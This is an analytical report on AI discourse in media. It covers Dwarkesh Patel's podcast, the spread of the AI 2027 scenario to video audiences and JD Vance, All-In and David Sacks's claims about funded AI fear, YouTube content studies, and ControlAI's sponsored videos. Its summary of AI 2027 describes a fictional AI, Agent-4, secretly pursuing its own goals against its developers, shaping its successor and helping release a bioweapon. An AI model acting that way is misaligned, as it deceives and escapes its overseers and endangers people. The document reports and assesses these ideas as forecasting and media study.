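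His relationship with his sources raises a similar concern about how hard he presses the heads of AI companies. Patel told Aschenbrenner that many of his ideas came from dinners where friends in the industry discussed what he should ask guests such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. This probably produces better technical questions, and fewer about how the companies treat critics, customers or regulators. An interviewer who needs chief executives to come back also has a reason not to embarrass them. One reader of his progress update, however, called his willingness to challenge guests the podcast's biggest strength.

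His questions to Aschenbrenner and Sutton support that reader's view, but neither man ran an AI company. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, wrote that the interview was "more than usual" a chance for the guest to explain his own perspective. Mowshowitz did not mean this as a complaint, since he thought Christiano's message was more important than his own commentary. A fairer test would be to count how often Patel asks again after a company head gives an evasive answer, compared with other interviewers of the same people.

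### Evidence that the podcast influences practitioners

The listener survey is the best evidence that practitioners hear the show, but its published results don't include what they believe or whether an episode changed their minds. Abramovitch's informal poll can't show this either, because it asked only about AI safety YouTubers, and nobody named Patel. According to *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Abramovitch thought few of Patel's videos counted as AI safety, while his collaborator Austin Chen wanted to include him because he reaches important people. Neither had measured what those people did after listening.

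Fortune gives a more concrete example of influence on investors. Technology shares fell in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, but a major fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." By then Leopold Aschenbrenner had a widely read set of essays and a hedge fund as well as one podcast appearance, so the analyst's trust in him may not have come from the podcast.

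The evidence about officials is even weaker. Fortune reports that policymakers circulated the essays, but doesn't name one who cited the episode. The sponsor page promises access to "deep technical talent" but doesn't trace any hires to the show. Jane Street may have the best data, because it gives Patel's listeners their own web address and could check which applicants first arrived through it.

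## AI 2027: from a written scenario to millions of viewers and the US vice president

In April 2025, ten months after the Aschenbrenner interview, Patel's podcast introduced another long forecast by a former OpenAI employee. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), tells a month-by-month story in which AI surpasses people at every mental task by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. By August, YouTube channels had turned the story into videos with millions of views, and the US vice president had said he'd read it. Because the original text is public, anyone can check how other people conveyed the authors' doubts when they retold the story.

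Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024, when he left because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He then founded the nonprofit AI Futures Project and wrote the scenario with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Alexander, whose newsletter Astral Codex Ten has paying subscribers, joined them as a part-time volunteer, according to his post *Introducing AI 2027* (2025). He mostly rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the rewriting probably contributed a great deal to the project's success.

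### What happens in the scenario

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. The authors measure the effect with a progress multiplier:

Progress multiplier = weeks the research would take without AI ÷ weeks it takes with AI

OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, so a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier reaches 3 in January 2027 and about 50 by the autumn, when a system called Agent-4 makes a year's progress every week. Such speeds can't last, because researchers would soon reach the limits of the technology. If they needed ten years to reach those limits unaided, they would need only 36.5 days with a multiplier of 100. In the story, the fast progress lasts long enough to produce superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at every mental task, by December 2027.

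Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, which cuts the company's lead. Later that year, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that Agent-4 has its own goals and is working against them. Someone leaks their memo about the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of ten executives and officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while China is about two months behind.

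In the "race" ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, the American and Chinese governments hand more and more decisions to their AIs, and in 2030 the AIs release a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes against continuing. OpenBrain returns to a design whose reasoning people can read and builds a superintelligence that does what its makers want, but the same small committee controls it.

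### What the authors said about their uncertainty

AI 2027 presents its story as a best guess and one of many possible futures, and compares the task of writing it to predicting the course of a third world war. It expresses more confidence in the part before 2027, which mostly extends existing trends. During 2027, progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than the story depicts. AI takes a year in the story to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming everyone, so that transition could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

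The date in the title was the authors' mode, the year they thought most likely, and their medians were later. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the forecaster gives an 82% chance that the event won't happen in 2027.

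Lead author Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing, but it had slipped to 2028 by the time they published. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. The year was the most memorable part of the project, and Lifland thinks the name encouraged people to fixate on it. The authors added a note about modes and medians to the introduction on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

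They were even less sure of the details. Lifland recalled thinking there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would develop the particular goals they have in the story. He thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with people's, would kill everyone, and said many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

A realistic story can't avoid unlikely details. Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always chose the most likely outcome would never include it, but the chance of it happening at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. This is a good reason to include strange events in a scenario, but readers and viewers can easily mistake each one for a prediction.

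### From Patel's podcast to JD Vance

Patel wrote in the notes to *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, his episode with Alexander and Kokotajlo, that he had come in sceptical and learned a great deal by raising objections. But the opening line of the same notes offered a breakdown of every month "until the 2027 intelligence explosion", as if the event were certain to happen that year.

Newspapers covered the scenario in the same week, so its early readers did not all come from podcasts. About a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that later interviewed Kokotajlo.

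On 15 May, Kokotajlo was the guest on Interesting Times, a New York Times podcast hosted by the columnist Ross Douthat, who greeted him as "herald of the apocalypse". Six days later, the podcast released Douthat's interview with Vice President JD Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (The New York Times, 2025). Vance said he was worried about AI and told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't name the scenario, but he almost certainly meant AI 2027.

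Vance added that he hadn't listened to Kokotajlo's episode, so although the podcast gave him an occasion to mention the scenario, there's no evidence that it persuaded him of anything. He might have found the text through a colleague, the press or publicity for the episode. The 80,000 Hours video can't have influenced him because it came out two months later.

Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. One critic took this as proof that the scenario had backfired, since AI 2027 was meant to warn people about unsafe AI, but readers like Vance had come away with a warning about losing to China. Another reader replied that American officials had wanted to beat China at every new technology for more than a decade, so it was a considerable achievement that the vice president hadn't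 dismissed a pause.

The second reading seems fairer to Vance, but the first is right that the story has a weakness as a warning, because the committee in the race ending has a respectable reason to carry on and a politician could sympathise with it. Neither reader could show that the scenario changed Vance's mind, since that would require knowing what he thought about a pause before he read it.

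There is also no clear link between Vance's reading of AI 2027 and any policy. In May 2026, when a reporter asked him about mandatory reviews of new AI models, he answered that President Trump wanted the administration to be pro-innovation, according to The Dialog's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). A month later, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) still found it unclear how his views might translate into policy. Convincing evidence of a link would be something like a draft order or an aide's account that mentioned the scenario.

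Vance's remark became good publicity for the scenario. In the 80,000 Hours video, the presenter says "politicians in Washington" had listened to Kokotajlo, then plays the clip of Vance, the only politician heard in that passage. A year later, Rodriguez and Cox of 80,000 Hours introduced the scenario as one that millions of people, including Vance, had read.

### The video versions

Drew Spartz of Species was among the first to turn the scenario into a popular video. At the advertising rates he quotes, the video's 2.86 million views by August 2025 would have earned $8,600 to $28,600.

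80,000 Hours released its own version in July 2025, as the first long video on its new channel, AI in Context. Aric Floyd, a former actor, presented it. The charity depends on grants and donations, so the channel didn't need to make money from viewers. Staff expected the video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, but it had 8.9 million by December.

They published their costs and results for this video and the next one, which was about Grok, the xAI chatbot that had called itself MechaHitler:

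| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost, including staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Average share of video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | about $0.40 |

The first video had been out for three months longer, but both were getting fewer views by then. Each dollar spent on the first video bought about 525 minutes of viewing, more than the most generous estimate for Robert Miles. However, this compares one hit with ten years of Miles's work, and the cost per hour varied a lot even between the same team's two videos.

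Advertising probably wouldn't have covered the video's $160,000 cost. At Spartz's rates, 8.9 million views would earn $27,000 to $89,000. Sponsorship might have made the video profitable, but no sponsor would have known in advance how popular it would be. If it had got 50,000 views, the top of the team's expectations, advertising would have brought in $500 at most. A new creator living on audience income could hardly have risked $160,000 for that return. In this case, grant funding may have affected the channel's production quality more than its message.

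The team attributed the success mainly to the story, the cinematic filming and Floyd's presentation. They also kept testing titles and thumbnails with YouTube's tools, which they considered crucial. The charity had announced the video to the 500,000 people on its mailing list, but the click-through rate rose after YouTube began showing it to other viewers. Praise from a famous creator seemed to matter less. The team saw no clear effect on views when Hank Green told his followers to watch the MechaHitler video twice, although many people said they had subscribed because of him.

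### What an hour of viewing is worth

The staff admitted that they lacked good data on who watched the videos or whether viewers behaved differently afterwards. They wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned but weren't sure what. When a researcher from an animal charity asked how they judged success, they replied that they hadn't yet settled on a final measure and didn't know how much impact they were having.

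The team compared the value of watching the video with that of reading the 80,000 Hours website. Website readers have usually gone looking for career advice, whereas YouTube may show the video to anyone. But the video also reaches people who would never have found the site. The team thought an hour of viewing could reasonably be valued at between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour of reading. At $0.11 per hour watched, the equivalent of an hour's reading therefore cost between $0.33 and $33. They considered even $33 fairly cheap compared with the charity's other programmes, but with a hundredfold range of estimates, the video could prove much less valuable than hoped.

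The careers advice attached to the video also drew criticism. One viewer followed its links and found that three of the top five jobs listed were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, companies trying to build the technology the video warned about. The viewer reasoned that if 1% of the audience considered changing careers, tens of thousands of people would take that route. A staff member at the charity told another critic that it doesn't list jobs improving the capabilities of leading companies' models and tries to choose roles that contribute to safety. Neither side had figures for how many viewers had applied for any role.

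Lifland believes many people are now entering AI safety because of the scenario, and that they probably understand the danger more clearly than people who arrive by other routes, but he gave AXRP no numbers. He was also disappointed by how little good work had built on the scenario. The authors had offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but the entries were less exciting than hoped.

### How the video handled uncertainty

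Floyd's opening presents an uncertain detail of one ending as the report's main prediction. Floyd tells viewers that the report "predicts the extinction of the human race", then adds "Unless we make different choices." The authors did think the race ending more likely. But they wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single one would make them seem too confident, and many of them put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at only about 50%.

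He is much more careful later. After describing both endings, he says events are very unlikely to unfold exactly as AI 2027 depicts and calls the scenario "not prophecy". He also plays clips of experts who disagree with it, including one who expects AGI to take at least a decade and another who suggests it will arrive in 2031. The 80,000 Hours video also labels events as part of a scenario throughout, so an attentive viewer would know that OpenBrain's story was imaginary.

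But these warnings start about three-quarters of the way through, and the average viewer watched 29% of the video. At most 39% of views could have reached the warnings (0.29 ÷ 0.75), and only if those viewers all left as the warnings began and everyone else left immediately, so the real share must be well below that. Most viewers therefore heard the opening prediction without the warnings. Most viewers of Spartz's video about the murder test probably missed its closing lines too.

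Floyd also understates the experts' disagreement. He tells viewers that none of them doubts "we're headed for a wild future" and that they differ only about when it will arrive. But one had just said that the slowdown ending's easy solution to alignment was a fantasy, and another had argued that the public would never accept either ending. Floyd doesn't mention that progress could be five times slower, or that the lead author's median forecast was later than 2027.

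The most detailed criticism came from a commenter who thought the video had left out three important caveats: the forecast depended on the authors' intuitions, their modeling choices largely determined the results, and it relied heavily on a disputed graph from the evaluation group METR. The graph shows the growth of AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person.

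The second caveat is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the time horizon doubles in six months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings get so short that infinitely many of them fit into a limited period:

Total time = first doubling time ÷ reduction per doubling = 6 months ÷ 0.10 = 60 months

If each doubling takes 15% less time instead, the total is 40 months. That small change, in a number that nobody can measure well, brings the date forward by 20 months. Lifland acknowledged to AXRP that such changes can greatly affect his results. He accepted some criticisms of the original model from Peter Johnson and others, and the team changed it. But he rejected the broader argument that such forecasts have little value.

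The same commenter objected to Floyd's first takeaway, that no fundamental problem or grand discovery seems to stand between us and AGI. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. They might answer differently now that AI has improved so much, but people who watched the video in July 2025 would reasonably have concluded that most experts agreed with Floyd.

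The closest thing to a reply is the explanation the makers gave at launch. They chose a story because people would watch one before they trusted the channel, whereas a general argument about extinction risk might need that trust first. One reader had the opposite intuition, that a specific set of predictions demands more trust than an argument that lays out its assumptions. Both could be right, since the makers were explaining why people would start watching and the reader was asking why they should believe what they heard.

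### How the dates changed, and who passed them on

By Lifland's 2026 AXRP interview, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to about 2030. Lifland's median for AI that can automate coding was 2032. At publication he had given 2030 for a slightly more demanding milestone, so his forecast had slipped by more than two years. He expected AGI around 2034 or 2035. Neither had ruled out 2027, and Kokotajlo still gave a 20% chance of AGI by the end of that year.

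80,000 Hours passed on some of this, but confusingly. Its September 2025 interview with Kokotajlo began with the entire soundtrack of the July video, so listeners first heard more than half an hour of material using the original dates. The episode's written summary, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, says he thinks AGI could arrive by 2029. The July video continued to attract new viewers, and for some time after its successor, the MechaHitler video, came out, it still got more views than the newer video on most days.

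The front page of the authors' forecasting model originally showed Lifland's numbers, and journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo even though the graphs were labeled with Lifland's name. The team eventually replaced them with Kokotajlo's.

Their next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), could cause a similar misunderstanding. In it, superintelligence is delayed until 2040 because the US and China agree to slow down. The scenario describes what its authors want to happen and isn't a revised forecast. The title of 80,000 Hours' interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, makes this distinction clear. The interview lasts more than three and three-quarter hours, and the segment on how the original scenario is holding up takes less than four minutes.

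Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved earlier again. The odds he gave in the late 2026 debate with Ege Erdil on Patel's podcast imply a median of about 2028, the same as when *AI 2027* came out. Someone who had seen only the 2025 video would now have a more accurate idea of his views than someone who had noted his revision to 2030 but missed this latest change.

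## The All-In podcast and the case that fears of AI are manufactured

David Sacks, one of the best-known critics of warnings like AI 2027, is an investor and one of the four hosts of All-In, a podcast about technology, business and politics. He thinks Americans distrust AI largely because a few rich donors have paid to frighten them. Sacks advised President Trump on AI until March 2026, and Fortune (2024) described him as closely associated with Vice President JD Vance, who read AI 2027.

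His co-hosts are Jason Calacanis, an early investor in Uber; Chamath Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive; and David Friedberg, who sold a company to Monsanto for $1.1 billion. They played poker together and started the show in March 2020. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Podcast Is Now Hot in Washington Too* (Sayre and Simonetti, 2025) reported that by July 2025 each episode was getting about 750,000 downloads and YouTube views.

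### How All-In makes money

All-In sells tequila and summit tickets to its audience. The encyclopedia entry *All-In (podcast)* reports that 7,500 bottles of the tequila at $1,200 each sold out within 48 hours, which would be $9 million at full price. According to Founders Crowd, a newsletter hostile to the show, the annual summit charges $7,500 a ticket and draws roughly 2,000 people, which would bring in $15 million before costs if everyone paid full price. Companies that buy ten or more tickets get their logo on the backdrop where guests pose for photographs, according to All-In Podcast's *Group Sales*.

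The hosts say they run no ads, and they may not be giving up much money. At the rates Drew Spartz quotes, an episode with 750,000 views would earn $11,000 to $75,000 from sponsors, or less than $4 million for 50 episodes. Sponsors might pay more to reach investors, but their events would probably still bring in more.

The audience may be worth even more to the hosts' other businesses. A person familiar with the show's production told The Information that the hosts used it to win business, find deals and get noticed by investors in their funds. In June 2026 Calacanis said that 3,000 people had applied to attend the show's investor conference and that the 550 "capital allocators" there represented $7 trillion (*All-In Liquidity*, 2026).

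All-In is audience-funded only in the narrow sense that it earns some income from its audience. The hosts could lose most of their listeners and stay rich, so audience capture is less likely for them than for someone like Ed Zitron. The hosts' friendships seem to matter more than their audience's demands. When Trump fell out with Elon Musk in June 2025, listeners were eager to hear about it, but the hosts at first declined to discuss it. Calacanis later described it as a dispute "between two of our friends".

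Sacks's investments also give him a reason to favour light regulation. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, reports that his firm, Craft Ventures, has stakes in the defence company Anduril and the AI coding company Replit. But an investor who sincerely expects AI to do great good would buy the same shares, so we can't tell from the holdings whether his views or his investments came first.

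### Sacks's positions and federal policy

Sacks opposed early regulation of AI before he had any government job. The hosts disagreed about it in April 2023, when Palihapitiya wanted an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, and Sacks thought that was premature.

Trump named Sacks his "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024, and Sacks stayed on as a host. His main legislative aim was preemption, a federal law that would override state laws on AI. Supporters argue that a giant company can easily comply with 50 different sets of rules but a small one can't. Congress considered a ten-year limit on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from a tax bill.

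Three weeks later All-In co-hosted a summit on "winning the AI race", where Trump gave a speech. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order was much weaker than what Sacks had wanted from Congress.

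In January 2026 Sacks warned that the US could lose the AI race through too much "pessimism" (Bove, 2026). He left his job as AI czar that March, after using up the 130 days allowed to a special government employee, and became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers (*David Sacks is done as AI czar*, 2026). Michael Toscano, who runs the conservative Institute for Family Studies, said "He failed to get preemption," in a remark The Slop quotes from The Verge. Toscano also thought Sacks had turned the White House against its own populist voters.

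Federal policy has also sometimes conflicted with the show's general outlook. In mid-2026 the White House intervened in Anthropic's release of its Mythos model on national security grounds. All-In covered this in an episode that also criticised government intervention in the economy, according to Shortform's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*.

Sacks's language has grown stronger since he left. In September 2026 he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Two days after that interview appeared, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Sacks had suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". When AI companies asked the government that autumn to coordinate a slowdown, Sacks called the request regulatory capture,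 meaning that the companies wanted rules to protect them from competitors.

### The super PAC that wasn't

In March 2026 Sacks endorsed the newly launched Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4), which is a type of nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, runs it. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that Sacks had launched "his own AI super PAC", though a super PAC is a different kind of organization, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates.

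The group said it would spend $100 million on the midterm elections. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the group planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to back. But Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reported that by June there was no record of the group spending anything on federal elections. A PAC with the same website had closed, though the group denied that its plans had ever depended on that PAC. The group had reposted footage from All-In on X, and its YouTube video praising American AI companies had 15 views.

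Sacks's connection to the group goes beyond an endorsement, though. In *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, Hashim (2026) found a Utah filing that listed three directors, two of them senior executives at Craft Ventures. Craft replied that it was not a donor to the group or involved in it, and that its employees may join nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Hashim still found no trace of the $100 million.

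### Did the podcast cause any of this?

The podcast probably didn't create Sacks's opinions, since he argued for them on the show well before he had power. It doesn't fully explain his appointment either. In June 2024 he hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home, which Trump complimented when he came on All-In that year. The council that Sacks now co-chairs also includes, as Revolving Door Project noted, Marc Andreessen, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg, none of whom hosts All-In.

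There is a better case that the show gave Sacks and his friends access to officials, and gave officials a sympathetic audience. Cabinet secretaries often appear on it, and the hosts have interviewed the Treasury secretary at the White House. People around the show also help phrases spread. In November 2025 Sacks used the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" on X, and the following April the newsletter of Calacanis's other podcast, This Week in Startups, ran an issue called *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*.

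Sacks had a popular podcast, a White House office and the president's support, but the Senate still voted 99 to 1 against his position on state AI laws. Even if All-In persuades legislators on some issues, it didn't persuade them on the policy he cared about most.

### The optimists' argument

AI could speed up medicine, science and economic growth, so delaying it would also harm people. Andreessen made this argument in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". This case for optimism doesn't depend on Sacks's theory about donors.

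A simple calculation shows how strong this argument is, and what it depends on. Suppose slowing AI down delays its benefits by several years but also makes extinction less likely. Counting only people alive today, the delay saves more lives than it costs if:

Reduction in extinction risk > deaths caused by the delay ÷ world population

If AI would eventually prevent a million deaths a year, a five-year delay would result in 5 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would have to reduce the risk of AI killing everyone by 0.06 percentage points to offset those deaths. If AI would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, the delay would result in 150 million more deaths, and the required reduction would be 1.9 percentage points.

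People who think extinction fairly likely will find either threshold low. Optimists can reasonably reply that a delay may not reduce the risk if nobody knows how to use the extra time, and that it could increase the risk if the US slows down and a less careful rival takes the lead. The second concern is why Sacks so often talks about China. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether slowing down would work. People who also count future generations would accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

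Optimists also have a reasonable complaint about conflicts of interest. Anthropic supports stricter rules than most of its rivals, and the Inquirer reports that its early investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. The two men are also the most influential donors to AI safety groups. If new rules hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic, they would have funded the campaign for those rules and owned part of the company that gained an advantage. Anthropic has said that all AI companies need more scrutiny, including itself.

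### Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research on the donors

Sacks took his evidence from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. She has mapped hundreds of organisations that study AI's existential risk or want strict limits on AI. She traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed exchange FTX. By her count, these donors had given more than $1 billion, and she concluded that the movement was "a top down one" (Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

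Weiss-Blatt is a committed critic of the movement. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026), she objected to a documentary that featured Eliezer Yudkowsky alongside the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. But her main finding about funding is fair. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that new money for AI safety still came from "the same handful of companies", whether through founders, employees or corporate budgets. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* draws a modest conclusion from such evidence, that journalists should tell readers which communities shape the debate about AI risk. That seems right, and it would apply equally to optimists who invest in AI.

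Sacks goes much further, claiming that this "propaganda money" changed public opinion. He cites a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which published those figures, also reported 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands, so Americans aren't unusually pessimistic for a rich country. China is also an odd example of opinion without propaganda, because its government controls the press.

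Most of the money also went to things other than publicity. Moskovitz's foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, had directed $336 million to AI safety research, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). The Inquirer found that donors had spent about a decade mainly trying to convince elite institutions and had only recently begun paying creators to reach the public. A campaign aimed at universities and think tanks is unlikely to have turned ordinary Americans against AI before the public campaign had properly begun.

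Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter about effective altruism, raised a similar objection when he spoke to Fortune. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses rather than the dangers the billionaires discuss. He also said that the network is more fragmented than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks suggest, and that rich people believing in a risk doesn't make it less serious. Open Philanthropy told Fortune that it supports technological progress and nonpartisan work on AI's risks.

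Weiss-Blatt's own newsletter supports part of Adelstein's case. An excerpt in Reletter's directory listing, *AI PANIC*, describes years of "human extinction" narratives that "failed to resonate with the public". If those narratives failed, they can't be the main reason the public is wary. A defender of Sacks could say that the same groups have since moved on to messages about jobs and children, but people had those worries anyway.

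Rich donors also pay for the optimistic side. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That total includes money from Anthropic, which gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safety rules. But the largest group, Leading the Future, wants light regulation. Axios reported that all $25 million it raised in the first quarter came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) says such spending aims to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them.

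### What 25,000 videos show

Free Systems' *Memes > Doom*, which the political economist Andy Hall shared in June 2026, examined about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026, with more than 2 billion views in total. Videos that embraced AI beat those that opposed it by about three to one. If donors had flooded the internet with fear, the opposite should be visible in what people watch.

They found the videos by searching for keywords linked to positive or negative feelings about AI and transcribed them with software. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, then decided whether each video was relevant and which side it was on, checked the answers more strictly and gave each video a topic. The researchers compared samples with their own judgements to set the thresholds. They called the two sides "adopters" and "resisters" and weighted the topics by views:

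| Adopter topics | Share | Resister topics | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memes and effects | 43% | Theft of creative work | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
| Education | 8% | General dislike of AI | 13% |
| Companionship | 4% | Extinction risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

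If the three-to-one ratio also applies to views, adopters had 75% of them and resisters 25%. Extinction risk would then account for 8% of the resisters' 25%, or 2% of all views, which is at most 40 million. Funny AI animals and similar clips would account for 32% of all views, about 16 times as much. Many of the popular extinction videos were clips of famous people, such as Geoffrey Hinton, giving their opinions.

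The ratio is much less reliable than the topics. The article says adopter videos outnumber resister videos, but it also says it weights topics by views, so it's unclear whether the ratio compares numbers of videos or numbers of views. The choice of keywords could also have changed the ratio, since searching for more cheerful terms would find more cheerful videos.

The biggest problem with the ratio is what counts as support. A reader of the article objected that a dancing panda meme shows that someone used AI, not what they think of it. Excluding memes lowers the ratio from 3 to about 1.7, and excluding creative tools as well lowers it to about 1.3. Another reader pointed out that a video with two million views and a comment section full of complaints about "AI slop" counts the same as one that viewers loved. That reader suspected the ratio measured what creators have an incentive to produce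 rather than what the public feels.

This helps to explain how so much cheerful AI content can exist alongside polls that show a wary public. People can laugh at an AI panda, use a chatbot to write a job application and still want the government to regulate the company that made it. The analysis also gives reason to doubt that videos easily change minds. If exposure alone worked, three years of funny and useful AI clips should have made Americans fond of the technology.

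### What creators gain from enthusiasm

AI-made videos can earn good money because they are cheap to produce. One student told Michigan Public (2025) that he made one or two clips a day about a kitten and its father, spending an hour or two on each. In his best month he made $9,000 from YouTube ads, more than he could expect to earn in a year in an entry-level job after graduating. Most people who try this presumably earn far less, since this was one successful creator's best month.

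Others sell lessons in how to do it. Tang and Wikström, researchers at Queensland University of Technology, interviewed an entrepreneur who ran six TikTok accounts with more than 100,000 followers each and taught his methods in a livestream with over 1,000 viewers. Such a teacher has to make AI look easy and profitable, because people won't pay for lessons in something that no longer makes money.

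Channels that review AI products or report AI news have a less obvious reason to be enthusiastic. Every new model gives them another video, and viewers have more reason to watch if the model is said to change everything than if it is called a slight improvement. Many channels also earn a commission when viewers sign up for a tool, and some take payment from AI companies. They can talk about other things without having to dismiss extinction risk. Law, a UC Davis researcher who is building a database of more than 50,000 YouTube videos about AI, makes the broader complaint that much of the public material about AI comes from companies with an interest in how governments regulate it.

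Few studies measure how these incentives affect content. In one small example, *How YouTube Frames ChatGPT Use in Education*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) searched YouTube for phrases such as "ChatGPT as a tutor" and "ChatGPT do my homework", then chose 52 videos and divided the transcripts into 557 passages. Of the videos, 25 presented ChatGPT mainly as a tutor that explains ideas, 10 as a way for students to practise, and 17 as a way to produce finished work.

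Warnings that ChatGPT could harm learning were rare in the first two groups, at 3.8% and 0.9% of passages. They were most common, at 19.3%, in the videos about producing finished work. So the creators who were keenest on quick results were sometimes critical of ChatGPT, and some of their viewers worried in the comments about relying on AI too much.

The study is less clear about whether quick results attract more viewers. Its abstract says that videos about finished work had about the same reach as those about practice, but concludes that content promising quick outputs reaches "far more learners" than content promoting deep engagement. Before they began, the researchers also removed sponsored videos and a few that promoted plagiarism or other shortcuts, which are the videos where money would be most likely to affect the message.

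## ControlAI's sponsored videos and the messages they sent to legislators

ControlAI is a British nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. It pays popular YouTube channels to make videos about extinction risk and ask viewers to write to their legislators. Most creators can count only views and hours watched, but ControlAI can also count some of what viewers did after watching.

### From a video to a legislator's inbox

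ControlAI pays channels with existing audiences to make videos about AI. Each video includes a call to action that directs viewers to ControlAI's website, where a tool helps them contact their representatives by email, letter or phone. This takes one to three minutes, according to ControlAI's *How You Can Help*. The British version of the tool finds the viewer's MP automatically.

People in other countries can copy a ready-made email from ControlAI's *Write to your representative*, which cites warnings of extinction from leading researchers and the heads of AI companies. A separate website for German and EU residents, *ai action*, recommends ControlAI to people who have only three minutes, because it can send a pre-written message instantly. People with more time can choose a more personal approach.

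Sponsorship gave ControlAI a far larger audience than its own channel did. By April 2026, the channel's videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 total views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration in 2025 got 1.6 million views, and an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science series, got 1.8 million. At the rates Drew Spartz quotes, sponsoring a video with 1.8 million views would cost $27,000 to $180,000, though ControlAI may have paid more or less for an entire episode.

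*ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, by ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti (2026), counts 14 videos made with creators between December 2024 and January 2026. The creators' channels had more than 20 million subscribers in total, but most subscribers don't watch any given video, so view counts measure reach better.

### Why a smaller channel produced more emails

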